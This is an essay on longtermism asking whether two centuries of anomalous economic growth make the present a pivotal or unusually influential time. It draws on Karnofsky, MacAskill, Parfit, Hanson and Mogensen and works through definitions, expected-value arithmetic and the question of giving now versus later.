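# Does living in an era of anomalous growth mean living at a pivotal time?

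## Present growth and the claim built on it

For about two hundred years the world economy has grown by a few percent a year. Growth was never close to this fast before, and simple arithmetic suggests that it cannot continue at this pace for more than a few thousand years. Some writers conclude that people living in this period have unusual influence over everything that comes after them. The argument matters most to people who give their money or careers to protecting the distant future, because it affects whether they should act now or save their resources for later.

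### Growth before and since industry

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projects that the world economy will grow by 3.2% in 2026 and by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028 (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for the year, down from 3.5% in 2025 (Associated Press, *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year*, 2026).

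An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3.2%, it doubles every 22 years, so a person who lived to 88 would see the world economy double four times, to sixteen times its size at her birth. Between the spread of farming, some 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution, most people lived near subsistence and output roughly followed population. By a rough estimate, both doubled about once every thousand years, or grew 0.07% a year. At that rate, the economy would have grown by about 6% in total over 88 years. Before farming, the doubling time may have been 250,000 years.

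Technology is harder to chart, but it seems to follow the same pattern. *This Can't Go On*, a 2021 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, uses Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery as a crude measure. The book begins in four million BC, and 553 of its 654 pages cover the time after 1500. Karnofsky admits that such reference works may favour the recent past.

All figures for the distant past are uncertain. Part of the problem is conceptual, because no price index can compare wealth between periods when people could buy such different things. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that the rich can now buy many things that nobody could buy in the past, while someone who wanted dodo meat above all else would have to consider some people in the past far richer than us.

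Researchers also disagree about the shape of past growth. David Roodman, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve of continuous acceleration, in which more ideas bring more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Extended forward, his curve reaches infinity this century, which can only mean very fast growth until something stops it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that history consists of separate modes (foraging, farming, industry), each with its own steady growth rate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration. It treats it as undisputed that the industrial period is much shorter than the earlier ones and its growth dramatically faster, which is all the claim about influence requires.

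### Why the rate cannot last

Karnofsky's calculation assumes growth of 2% a year. This is lower than the world figure, which includes poor countries catching up, because he wants the rate at which rich countries advance. (The IMF's 2026 forecast for advanced economies is 2.1%, close to his figure.) At 2% the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3×10⁷⁰ times today's size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling far faster than light. Each atom within reach would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

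MacAskill credits the argument to Hanson, who made it earlier in *Limits to growth* (2009). Hanson assumed a doubling time of fifteen years for ten thousand years, which gives a total growth factor of 10²⁰⁰, according to the passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*. Fifteen years is on the fast side, since it implies growth of 4.7% a year. MacAskill redoes the calculation at 2% and finds that after 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times present-day world output for every atom in the galaxy.

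These versions use different inputs, and MacAskill's figure implies about a thousand times fewer atoms than Karnofsky's ceiling. The difference hardly matters, because at 2% growth a thousandfold error in the number of atoms moves the date by about 350 years. The growth rate matters more, as shown by the following figures, which come from the doubling formula with a limit of 10⁷⁰.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow by a factor of 10⁷⁰ |
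|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (farming era, rough estimate) | 1,000 years | 230,000 years |
| 2% (Karnofsky, MacAskill) | 35 years | 8,100 years |
| 3.2% (OECD projection for 2026) | 22 years | 5,100 years |
| 4.7% (Hanson) | 15 years | 3,500 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 230 years |

Even growth at the farming-era rate would eventually reach the limit. MacAskill estimates that Earth will stay habitable for on the order of a billion years, and growth by a factor of 10⁷⁰ over a billion years averages less than 0.00002% a year. If civilization lasts that long and the limit is roughly right, nearly all of its history will have almost no growth.

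Energy gives a much nearer limit, but only on the stronger assumption that energy use keeps growing with the economy. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) starts from the growth of energy use in the United States, typically 2.9% a year since 1650. If that growth continued, waste heat alone would make the Earth's surface unbearably hot within a few hundred years, whatever the technology. But an economy can grow without using more energy, which also makes energy use a poor measure for comparing output across history. MacAskill notes that US output rose by about 50% over twenty years while energy consumption did not rise at all. The atoms argument allows for any such gain in efficiency, which is why its limit is thousands of years away.

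Karnofsky sees three ways the present period of growth could end. Growth could fade into stagnation. It could explode, if a technology such as advanced AI expanded the supply of minds as factories expanded the supply of goods. It would then hit limits quickly, since an economy could double every month for at most about twenty years. Or a catastrophe could set civilization back so far that it never regains today's growth. Official forecasters, who look a few years ahead, expect none of these. Xinhua reports that the OECD estimates AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it is used more widely and intensively.

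### Does value need atoms?

Many of Karnofsky's readers thought the conclusion was obvious. Others thought it was a mistake, because economic value isn't measured by the amount of material used. A better song doesn't require more material than a worse one, and with enough ingenuity people might keep improving their lives forever with the same materials.

Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, grants that this is conceivable. Suppose someone discovers an experience so good that the market values it at 10⁸⁵ dollars, about 10⁷¹ times what the world now produces in a year. One person having it would push the economy past the mark, with no more matter than a human body. Karnofsky explains that, at such a price, a person indifferent to risk would, roughly speaking, gladly accept almost certain death for one chance in 10⁷¹ of having the experience. If there were one person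 for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the bet, probably none would win.

His other calculation is more generous to the objection. He assumes that the best single second of a human life is worth as much as a whole year of world output, which is too high because that year's output includes the second in question. He then supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person living a full year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he miscounted the seconds in a year.) If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

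Karnofsky's argument is not a proof, and he does not offer it as one. He says he takes "2% growth" to mean 2% more of whatever is really valuable each year, and measured GDP need not behave like that. His example also leaves out a way that value could grow faster than the amount of matter. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *This can't go on* recalls that the philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Hanson in 2009, thought there might be economies of scale with consciousness, so that one very large mind could be worth more than many small ones made of the same material. Hanson later left some room for this possibility. In a passage that appears in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he calls such growth seemingly impossible "at least for value gains of human-like psychologies".

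So physics does not strictly rule out ten thousand more years of growth at 2%, but the objection lacks a reason to expect them. The trend is two centuries old, and it would have to continue for another hundred centuries while what people are and what they enjoy changed completely. Karnofsky thinks that anyone able to produce value at such densities would understand the general principles behind it, and would approach the limit quickly rather than at 2% a year. That seems right to me, and although my impression is weak support, the burden of proof is on those who expect such a young trend to last so long.

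### From growth to influence

The step from "growth is unusual" to "people now are unusually important" goes beyond this arithmetic and comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or matter most, when deciding what to do now. If humanity survives for even a small part of the billion years that Earth may remain habitable, almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so longtermists want to know when those people's prospects are determined. They are therefore interested in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of what the future could have been. A permanent tyranny would count, even if humanity survived.

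The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the claim decades before anyone tied it to growth figures. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the part of moral theory about future generations the most important, since "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He gave the idea its name in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." After two centuries of scientific and technological discovery, he continued, the world "has never changed as fast", and people would soon have still greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He argued that if they acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period.

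MacAskill, who collects these passages, remarks that in print Parfit simply asserts the claim. The 2011 passage mentions rapid change alongside importance without explaining how one leads to the other, and its reference to new powers suggests that rapid change may matter only because of the powers it brings. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, Parfit argued instead that humans may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, and that until they have spread to other planets, a single disaster could wipe them out. One could accept that reasoning even in a world with no economic growth. His claim also covers "the next few centuries", which is much longer than any reader's lifetime.

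Hanson showed that the current speed of growth is temporary. His calculation concerns limits to growth, and others used it to make claims about influence. Karnofsky took it up in his 2021 "most important century" series, where *This Can't Go On* extends the argument from a remarkable era to a remarkable century. He argues that the twentieth and twenty-first centuries are the two fastest-growing so far, and that the present one could become the fastest of all time by a wide margin, if the right technology arrives, or could be the last. He stresses that this follows from basic observations, without detailed reasoning about AI, which he leaves to other posts in the series. Growth plays a fairly modest role in his case. He uses it mainly to answer people who demand extraordinary evidence for a drastic break this century because they think it would violate a long record of steady growth. He replies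 that the steady period is a small part of a longer history in which growth varied much more.

MacAskill's paper, which became a chapter in a 2022 volume on Parfit's legacy, gives growth more weight but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He asks whether people today are among the most influential who will ever live, where influence means, roughly, how much good a unit of resources can be expected to do if someone spends it directly. He considers rapid economic and technological progress the strongest argument that they are. If the fate of the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, a period of rapid invention is more likely to produce one of them. He rejects the conclusion because fast growth may well continue for centuries, so it does little to distinguish the present from the rest of that period, and because later people will probably know much more about how to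 use what they inherit. He thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years but have probably not been born yet.

MacAskill and Karnofsky accept the same arithmetic but draw different conclusions from it. They disagree about three claims: that fast growth means lasting outcomes are now being settled, that people alive today can foresee those outcomes well enough to improve them, and that they can do so better than the later people to whom they could leave their resources. Does living in an era of anomalous growth give good reason to believe all three?

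## What it means for a time to be pivotal

Parfit called the next few centuries the most "important" in history, Karnofsky applies the same word to the present century, and MacAskill asks who is most "influential". These claims differ, and Karnofsky admits that he uses his own phrase loosely. Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* gives it two meanings. The more modest one is that humans as we know them will cease to be the main force in world events this century, so it is their best chance to shape what comes after. The more ambitious one is that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because a stable civilization with "locked in" values will begin to spread through it for billions of years. Karnofsky roughly estimates that, if someone develops AI this century that can automate scientific and technological work,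 the modest claim has at least a 50% chance of being true and the ambitious one at least 25%. He chose the phrase largely as a "wake-up call" about the stakes, which is a fair use for a slogan, but it doesn't settle whether a donor should spend her money this year or in fifty years.

In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) test six definitions of the term from philosophers, futurists and activists, and propose another based on decision theory. They ask whether each definition puts human agency at the centre, matters for decisions, and has implications for the use of resources. No definition fully meets all three criteria, and they recommend thinking about specific risks and decisions without the idea of a hinge. This is sensible advice for someone who has already decided to work on a particular risk. But the growth argument is about a whole period,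 and to judge it we must first settle which property of the period it concerns.

### Five properties of a time

A time is statistically unusual if some measurable feature of it is rare in the rest of history. The present easily qualifies because of its growth, but almost any period has some feature that qualifies. The seventeenth century was the last with living dodos, for example, and nobody thinks this gave people then special influence over the future.

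A time is eventful if a lot changes during it. Fast growth nearly guarantees this, since an economy can hardly double every 22 years while people keep working and living as their grandparents did. But the changes may be reversible, or they may be ones that would have happened whatever anyone chose.

A time is high-stakes if the outcomes that could follow from it differ greatly in value. Such a time may be uneventful. For example, if a large asteroid were heading for Earth and nobody had noticed, daily life would go on as usual.

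A time is pivotal if what people do during it could determine long-lasting outcomes, whether or not they can know this. High stakes aren't enough, because people may have no power over which outcome occurs. MacAskill calls a time influential if an extra unit of resources spent directly on doing good would do an unusually large amount of expected good. A pivotal time can fail to be influential if the people living in it have no idea what to do.

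Growth figures show that the present is unusual and make it very likely that it is eventful. Concluding that it is high-stakes, pivotal or influential requires a further premise about what growth does.

The answer may also depend on how long "a time" is and whose future we consider. Karnofsky imagines the first bacteria claiming that no other five billion years would matter as much as theirs, since complex animals would evolve from them in that time. Those animals could later have said the same of their eon, and someone living in the Scientific Revolution could have said it of her millennium. Digital people (minds running on computers) might one day say it of a decade, and their successors might say it of a single day. "And they could all be right!" he writes. If so, they are right about how much followed from their times, though the bacteria could not have acted on that knowledge.

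In a footnote, Karnofsky considers the objection that past centuries also affected the distant future. He replies that those effects were highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions taken closer to the transition he expects. A medieval peasant's choices may have changed who was born in every later century, so the peasant's time could count as pivotal if lasting effects were enough. Karnofsky sets it aside because nobody could have foreseen those effects and used that power on purpose, so his claim about this century is partly about deliberate influence.

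### Critical junctures

Political scientists have a concept close to that of a pivotal time, the critical juncture. Many who study how institutions develop describe long periods of stability, in which earlier choices limit later ones, broken by short critical junctures in which much more is possible. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The probability must be higher during the juncture than before or after it.

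This definition does not require anything to change. During a critical juncture the usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, so powerful people have more options and their decisions matter more, but they may still restore the old order. Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses, and warn that scholars who ignore them will draw the wrong lessons from the cases where change did come. One of their examples is Capoccia's study of European democracies between the world wars, some of which collapsed while others survived a crisis. In the survivors, the decisions of the governing elites played an important part in preventing collapse. A historian who judged periods by how eventful they were might overlook the survivors, although their leaders' choices mattered just as much.

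Capoccia and Kelemen insist that a juncture is critical for a particular institution, so it would be the converse mistake to assume that a period of upheaval is critical for everything. A crisis may remake a country's party system without changing its form of government, and an institution may face its own critical juncture while those around it are stable. Similarly, someone who calls the present pivotal for the long-term future should be able to say which lasting feature of civilization is open to change now and likely to be much less so later.

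A critical juncture must be brief relative to the process it starts. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one a year later. By this standard, even several centuries of fast growth would be brief if civilization lasts for millions of years. However, Capoccia and Kelemen add that absolute length matters too, because the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely it is that some constraint will return and narrow people's choices. A period of centuries would more plausibly contain several junctures, separated by ordinary constrained politics, than form a single long one.

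They also distinguish critical junctures from tipping points, which creates a difficulty for the growth argument. At a tipping point, a cause that has built up slowly passes a threshold, and a sudden change follows. The change may be dramatic, and people on the verge of it might have been able to prevent it. But when the cause is cumulative, the outcome becomes steadily more likely over a long time, and there is no brief moment when choices are especially likely to matter. Two centuries of compound growth look much more like a cumulative cause than such a moment. If growth alone were leading to some lasting outcome, people would be living through the approach to a tipping point, and their era could be momentous without being pivotal. The growth argument is therefore stronger if growth creates moments when choices matter more, for instance by introducing new technologies before anyone has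 settled the rules for their use.

Finally, the choices that matter may belong to very few people. The economist Brian Arthur, whom Capoccia and Kelemen quote, describes an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to favor one side, the rest follow. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in Europe, political decisions often settled the question. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. A carter in Warsaw lived through the same juncture as Napoleon but had almost no say in the outcome.

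### MacAskill's definition

MacAskill wants a concept that helps people decide whether to give now or give later. He defines the influentialness of a time as "how much expected good one can do with the direct expenditure" of a unit of resources at that time. Direct expenditure excludes investment, by which he means both financial saving and time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists, people who want to do good without favouring their own place or period.

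Like Capoccia and Kelemen, he has to account for the very different opportunities of people alive at the same time. His example is a rural farmer in the Central African Republic, who could not reach the opportunities to safeguard the long-term future even if the present were the most influential time ever. So he applies the concept to person-times, meaning particular people at particular times. A donor then has to decide who should spend her money, as well as when.

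On MacAskill's definition, a person's influence depends on what she could do, even if she doesn't do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and had the chance to talk him out of entering politics, would have been highly influential even if she chose not to try. This matches the near misses of political science, in which change was possible but didn't happen. It also suits a concept meant to guide decisions, because people have to decide before they act.

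Influence also depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. He calls the hunter-gatherer's time "pivotal" but not particularly influential. Later people could therefore be more influential than those alive today, even with worse opportunities, if they understood those opportunities well enough.

"Expected good" uses the probabilities of the person deciding now, even when the resources would go to future people who know more. MacAskill explains this with the standard method for valuing information. Suppose you think you have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources correctly and a future person would have an 80% chance. Using it correctly is worth 1, and a mistake is worth nothing. You then expect 0.6 of value from using the unit yourself and 0.8 from passing it on, so you should pass it on,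 and you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 of value to do so. If value is proportional to the resources that arrive, you could lose up to a quarter of them on the way and do no worse, since three-quarters of 0.8 is 0.6.

The same reasoning applies if the future person would have different options. If your best option is worth 1 and hers is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, her expected value is 1.25, so passing the unit on is better. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, her expected value is 0.65, so spending the unit yourself is better. MacAskill suggests thinking of future people, "somewhat cold-heartedly", as machines for converting resources into good outcomes.

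He leaves out investment because otherwise earlier people would nearly always count as more influential. If money reliably grows, an early generation can save it and pass on a larger sum to whichever later generation can use it best. So he compares the influence of two times only by the good that people could do by spending at those times.

### Influence as a product

MacAskill connects his concept of influence to the economist Philip Trammell's model of the timing of philanthropy. In the basic version, the expected good done at a time depends on how much philanthropists spend, how quickly the returns to spending diminish, and a scale factor for how good the opportunities are. MacAskill identifies influence with this scale factor, though he thinks Trammell's name for it, "hingeyness", sounds too unserious.

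The scale factor differs from the value of one more unit of spending. Suppose the good done at time t is a × ln(x), where x is total spending and a is the scale factor. An extra unit adds about a/x. If philanthropists at some later time are already spending ten times as much, an extra unit does a tenth as much good then, even if a is the same. A donor with one more unit to spend cares about a/x, so for her, influence is best understood as the marginal expected value of resources, which is the expected good that one more unit would do given what others are already spending.

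To see what could make this large, take a single outcome that could turn out well or badly, and split the marginal value into three parts:

influence ≈ stakes × persistence × change in probability

Here stakes means how much better the good outcome is each year the difference lasts, persistence means the expected number of such years, and the last term is how much one more unit of resources raises the chance of the good outcome. The formula is only an illustration, since real spending affects many outcomes at once and the value at stake may vary from year to year.

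Persistence can vary enormously. Later events eventually override most effects. If the chance of this happening is 1% each year, an effect lasts 100 years on average. If the chance is one in a million, it lasts a million years on average, and the same act does ten thousand times as much good. An event that causes lock-in, after which some feature of civilization such as its ruling values persists for a very long time, can therefore matter far more than one that does more good for a generation.

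Even preventing extinction is worth little if the effects don't last. MacAskill notes that if the risk of extinction is high and stays high indefinitely, we shouldn't expect a very long future, so the usual reason for giving such weight to reducing the risk no longer applies. He reports Ord's estimate that existential risk this century is about one in six. If all of that is extinction risk, and the risk is the same in every later century, humanity would survive five more centuries on average. Removing only this century's risk would raise the average to six. If instead the danger ends with this century and humanity then lasts for the billion years that Earth may remain habitable, or ten million centuries, removing this century's risk would add a sixth of that to the average, about 1.7 million centuries. The same reduction in risk is therefore more than a million times as valuable if later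 centuries are safe.

The change in probability can also be negative, because a donor who acts on false beliefs may make the good outcome less likely. MacAskill warns that if people today are badly enough mistaken about morality, even their best-intended efforts could do harm.

We can compare his examples of the hunter-gatherer and the acquaintance of Hitler with two others: an asteroid that nobody can deflect, and a boom that changes daily life for a few decades but has no lasting effect.

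| Case | Stakes | Persistence | Change in probability | Pivotal? | Influential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer who could shape everything but cannot know it | Very high | Very long | Large for the right act, about zero for the act he would choose | Yes | No |
| Someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will do and could dissuade him | Very high | Long | Large | Yes | Yes, even if she does nothing |
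| Fatal asteroid that nobody can deflect | Very high | Permanent | Zero | No | No |
| Boom that leaves no lasting trace | Moderate | Short | Could be large | No | Not through the long-term future |

The hunter-gatherer lacks influence only if he has no reason to think that any act is more likely to help than to harm, so that the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Suppose instead he knew that one of a thousand possible acts would secure a wonderful future and that the other 999 would do nothing. Picking one at random would give him a one-in-a-thousand chance of achieving an astronomically large good, which would still make him extremely influential. People who know little may therefore still have considerable influence if they know which direction is better.

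The person in 1910 is influential only because MacAskill stipulates that she knows what is coming. Hitler was then a young man selling pictures in Vienna, and nobody who met him could have known what he would do, so his actual acquaintances were in the same position as the hunter-gatherer.

A time can be dangerous without being influential. MacAskill says that if the risk of extinction were high but nobody could reduce it, that would be historically interesting but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. People's influence can also change while the danger stays the same. In 1600 nobody knew about the risk from asteroids or could have done anything about it, whereas today, he writes, there are numerous methods for deflecting an asteroid if astronomers detect it in time.

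The boom might give people excellent opportunities to help those around them, and someone who cared only about the present generation could reasonably call it influential. A longtermist would find it unremarkable, since nothing done during it would make a difference a thousand years later. It is the only one of the four cases with a growth anomaly. We can't tell from growth figures alone whether a boom is of this kind or one that permanently changes the course of history.

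### Objections to the definition

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) accepts that MacAskill has made the subject more rigorous but finds his central concept ambiguous in several places. Mogensen also disputes MacAskill's use of base rates, the probabilities given to a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. His objections to the definition arise from MacAskill's separate argument that influence has risen over history, mainly because people have learned more about science and morality.

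MacAskill says that the relevant probabilities are ours. One complaint is that if we use them to judge what people in the past could do, their ignorance makes no difference, because we can see which of their options had momentous effects. The hunter-gatherer would then be enormously influential after all. Moral error raises a similar difficulty. MacAskill says that influence depends on what people could do, and someone with terrible moral views could still do what is best, even though she is less likely to choose it.

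Mogensen's repair is to ask how much good a person would have done if she had tried to do the most good. We use her own factual and moral beliefs to work out what she would have chosen, and then use ours to judge how good that choice was. This gives the verdicts MacAskill wants, because the hunter-gatherer would have tried and missed his opportunity, while the informed person in 1910 would have tried and succeeded. It also fits the 60% and 80% example, where you estimate how often someone else would make the choice you consider correct. MacAskill probably had something like this in mind. But people who wanted to do the most good might have chosen to invest, so we have to imagine them trying to do the most good through direct spending in particular. Mogensen finds this goal somewhat unnatural but doesn't think that defeats the repair.

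Mogensen thinks the distinction between direct spending and investment causes deeper problems. Earlier people can affect everything that later people do, so it seems strange that later people could have more influence. He thinks this is possible only because the technical definition counts much of what past people achieved through their successors as investment. The claim therefore depends on where direct spending ends and investment begins. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment. Yet he gives the shaping of lasting values, for instance through religious institutions, as a possible example of high influence in 1600, which implies that it counts as direct spending. Mogensen asks why the line should fall there. He also asks how to classify money spent on recruiting altruists and time spent making existing altruists more powerful, since both seem to belong with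 time spent on recruitment.

Longtermists can't distinguish investment from direct spending by whether it aims at good results in the distant future or soon. They believe that effects on the far future matter most, so under this definition nearly everything they recommend would be investment, and there would be no question left about whether to invest.

It may be better to count spending as investment to the extent that it leaves later people free to choose how to use what it produces. A savings account leaves them almost every choice, while deflecting an asteroid leaves them nothing to decide about that asteroid. This would explain MacAskill's apparently arbitrary line, since new altruists can decide for themselves what to do, while someone who fixes the values of later generations has partly decided for them. It also fits his purpose, because later people's better judgement is a reason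 to wait only if waiting lets them use it. But it makes the distinction a matter of degree. A new field of research, for example, solves some problems directly and also trains people who can work on others, so the influence of a time would depend on how much of such projects we counted as investment.

Mogensen's last complaint is that MacAskill compares the wrong quantities. Let D be the expected good done by spending a unit of resources directly at a given time, and I the expected good done by investing it then instead. One could call a time more influential if D is higher, or if D − I is higher. MacAskill seems to use D, but someone choosing between spending and investing needs to know whether D or I is larger when she chooses. Mogensen asks us to suppose that D has risen throughout history and that I has always equaled it. That record would suggest that spending and investing are equally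 good today, so it would be a mistake to infer from the rise in D that one should save.

This shows that a rising D doesn't settle the matter, but D and I are not independent. Invested resources do good when somebody eventually spends them. If one unit becomes G units by a later date, and returns don't diminish, investing it is worth G times the value of D at that date. For I to equal D while D keeps rising, G must be less than one. In Mogensen's example, then, invested resources must shrink over time, perhaps because governments seize them or because the heirs stop caring about the original purpose. This is plausible, since it has often happened to old fortunes and foundations. Comparing levels of influence is therefore useful only together with an estimate of how much of what people save will reach those who would use it well.

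### From unusual growth to acting now

With these distinctions, the argument from growth to action has four steps.

1. Output and technology are growing much faster than in most of the past and, probably, most of the future.
2. Because of this, people's choices are now settling outcomes that will last a very long time.
3. People alive now can foresee those outcomes, and affect them, well enough for extra resources to do unusually much expected good.
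4. They can do more good by spending resources directly than by leaving them to later people.

Only the first step concerns a statistic. The second is that the time is pivotal, which requires high stakes, long persistence and some act that would change the outcome. The third adds the knowledge that the hunter-gatherer lacked. The fourth compares people alive now with anyone to whom they could pass resources. The influence of someone in ancient Rome is therefore irrelevant here, as is that of someone a million years from now if nothing saved today could reach them.

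The advice for a longtermist depends on which step fails. If growth does not affect lasting outcomes, she can ignore it. If it does, but nobody can yet tell which acts would help, she might fund research or preserve resources until someone can. If people today can help but their successors could help more, she should save or recruit, provided that enough of what she passes on will reach them.

She doesn't have to think that every step is probably true. Suppose she gives the second step a 50% chance, the third a 50% chance if the second holds, and the fourth a 50% chance if the third holds. The whole chain then has a one in eight chance of holding. Suppose also that spending now would do twenty times as much good as saving if the chain holds, and half as much if it doesn't. The expected value of spending is then 20/8 + 0.5 × 7/8, or about 2.9 times that of saving, so she should spend now even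 though she thinks the argument probably fails. If spending now would do only three times as much good when the chain holds, the figure would be about 0.8, and she should save.

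## How far an unusual growth rate narrows down the most influential time

Even if nobody knew how growth might affect the distant future, the fact that the present is so unusual might still be evidence that it is especially influential. Someone guessing where in a billion years of history the most influential moment lay could reasonably pick the one short stretch that looks nothing like the rest. MacAskill argues that even if you think there is only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth, you should give at least a 10% chance to the idea that "we are among the most influential 10,000 years".

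### From 10% to a window of 10,000 years

The step works because growth near today's rate can hardly last more than 10,000 years, so the whole fast-growth period, including the present, fits into a window of about that length. If the most influential time falls in the period, it also falls in the window. The 10% is a minimum because the most influential time could fall in the window for reasons unrelated to growth.

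Living in the 10,000-year window is not, by itself, strong evidence of living at an especially influential time. A single decade might settle everything, and people in the other 9,990 years might have no special influence, just as a town can be home to the country's richest person while everyone else there is poor.

The step also assumes that history contains only one fast-growth period. MacAskill thinks that if a disaster destroyed advanced civilization, people would very likely rebuild it, partly because moving from farming to industry took only thousands of years the first time. Each recovery would bring another industrial revolution. If there were four such periods and we had no way to tell them apart, ours would get a quarter of the 10%.

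### What could justify the 10%

MacAskill does not derive the 10% but presents it as a figure that even a doubtful reader might accept. It requires stronger evidence than it seems to. The 10,000-year window is 1/100,000 of a billion years, so before we consider growth, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the most influential time. Raising this to 10% means multiplying the odds by about 11,000. Elsewhere in the chapter, MacAskill notes that statisticians call evidence "decisive" when it multiplies the odds by 100.

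The present's strangeness alone may not justify such a large increase, because other times are strange too. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 blog post that preceded his chapter, MacAskill lists twelve candidates for the most influential time. Seven are past: the hunter-gatherer era, the age in which today's major religions began to form, the colonial period, the founding of the United States, the Second World War, the creation of the United Nations and similar bodies, and the Cold War. Five are possible future events: a final world war, the triumph of a single religion, the formation of a world government, and the first settlement of other solar systems and later of other galaxies. Giving each a 10% chance of being the most influential because it is distinctive would bring the total to 120%, which is more than the possible 100%.

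Three of the seven past candidates fall within the last hundred years or so, but this is weaker evidence for the influence of fast-growth periods than it might seem, because MacAskill, who drew up the list, lives in such a period and knows its events best. He warns that people more easily see the importance of what is happening around them than of events in unfamiliar societies or in a future they cannot picture.

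The 10% estimate depends on having a reason to think growth matters more than the other ways a time can be unusual. MacAskill's reason is that rapid invention is more likely to produce a decisive technology. Suppose you think this has a 20% chance of being right, and that if it is right, the most influential time has a 50% chance of falling in the fast-growth period. The probability is then 10%. That is a modest figure for someone who takes the causal argument seriously, though someone who gives it no weight has little reason to go far above 1 in 100,000.

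### This century's share

Even if we grant the 10%, it applies to the whole period. The following figures illustrate how much of it might fall in the present century, but they are not estimates.

A billion years contains ten million centuries, so if we know nothing else, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most influential. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls within a 10,000-year period of fast growth. Divided evenly, that gives each of the period's 100 centuries a 0.1% chance. This is a 10,000-fold increase, but the odds against the present century are still 999 to 1. If fast growth lasts only five centuries, the same 10% gives each a 2% chance.

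| Length of fast-growth period | Each century's chance if the period gets 10% | Each century's chance if the period gets 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 years | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 500 years | 2% | 10% |
| 200 years | 5% | 25% |

Halving the length of the fast-growth period raises the probability that the present century is the most influential time as much as doubling the probability that the period contains that time. The growth argument therefore depends on an estimate of how long fast growth will last, and the atoms calculation gives only a maximum.

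When the length of the period is unknown, averaging the chances, rather than the lengths, gives the right estimate. Suppose five centuries and 100 centuries are equally likely. The present century's chance of being the most influential is then half of 2% plus half of 0.1%, or 1.05%, and almost all of this comes from the possibility that the period is short. Averaging the lengths first would give 52.5 centuries and a chance of 0.19%, which is more than five times too low.

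But the two inputs aren't independent, because the reason the period is short affects how likely it is to contain the most influential time. If growth ends soon because AI or something like it pushes the economy to its physical limits within a few generations, most of the important inventions probably happen in those generations, and 10% may be too low. If growth fades because people run out of ideas or have fewer children, the decisive inventions may never arrive, or may come slowly over the following ten thousand years. In that case, the probability is divided among fewer centuries, but the total is also lower.

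### Years, people or doublings

Spreading the probability evenly over centuries is also a choice. MacAskill's claim is about people, and spreading the probability evenly over people can give very different answers. The answers are the same if every century has the same population. If the population doubled every century for twenty centuries, the first century would contain fewer than one in a million of the period's people. If it halved every century, the first would contain about half of them.

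Something decisive is more likely to happen in a century with more people to do it, but each person tends to have a smaller part in it. MacAskill's 2019 post gives the example of the seventeenth century, which had about a fifth as many people as the twentieth. Even if the twentieth century mattered more overall, an altruist might have been able to do more good in the seventeenth.

If technological progress is what makes a time influential, it would be more natural to measure this century's share of the future in progress rather than years. Doublings of the economy are a crude unit of progress. Growth by a factor of 10⁷⁰ takes about 233 doublings, and a century of 2% growth provides nearly three of them, or 1.2% of the total. That share would be the same even if the other 230 doublings took a billion years. If the limit is only 10²⁰ times today's economy, the century's share is about 4%, and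 if explosive growth reaches the limit before 2100, its share is 100%.

By this count, the present century looks like a much stronger candidate for the most influential than it did as one of ten million equal centuries. But this result depends on measuring progress in percentages. An economy 10³⁰ times the size of today's that grew by only a millionth of a percent a year would still add 10²² times present world output every year. If the chance of a decisive discovery depends on the total amount of thinking people do, rather than on how fast the economy grows, nearly all of that chance lies in the far future. Doublings seem to me the better guide for a young civilization that is still finding out which basic technologies are possible, since nuclear fission can be discovered only once, however large the population. But that is a judgement about how invention works, and we can't settle it with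 growth statistics.

### The simmer scenario

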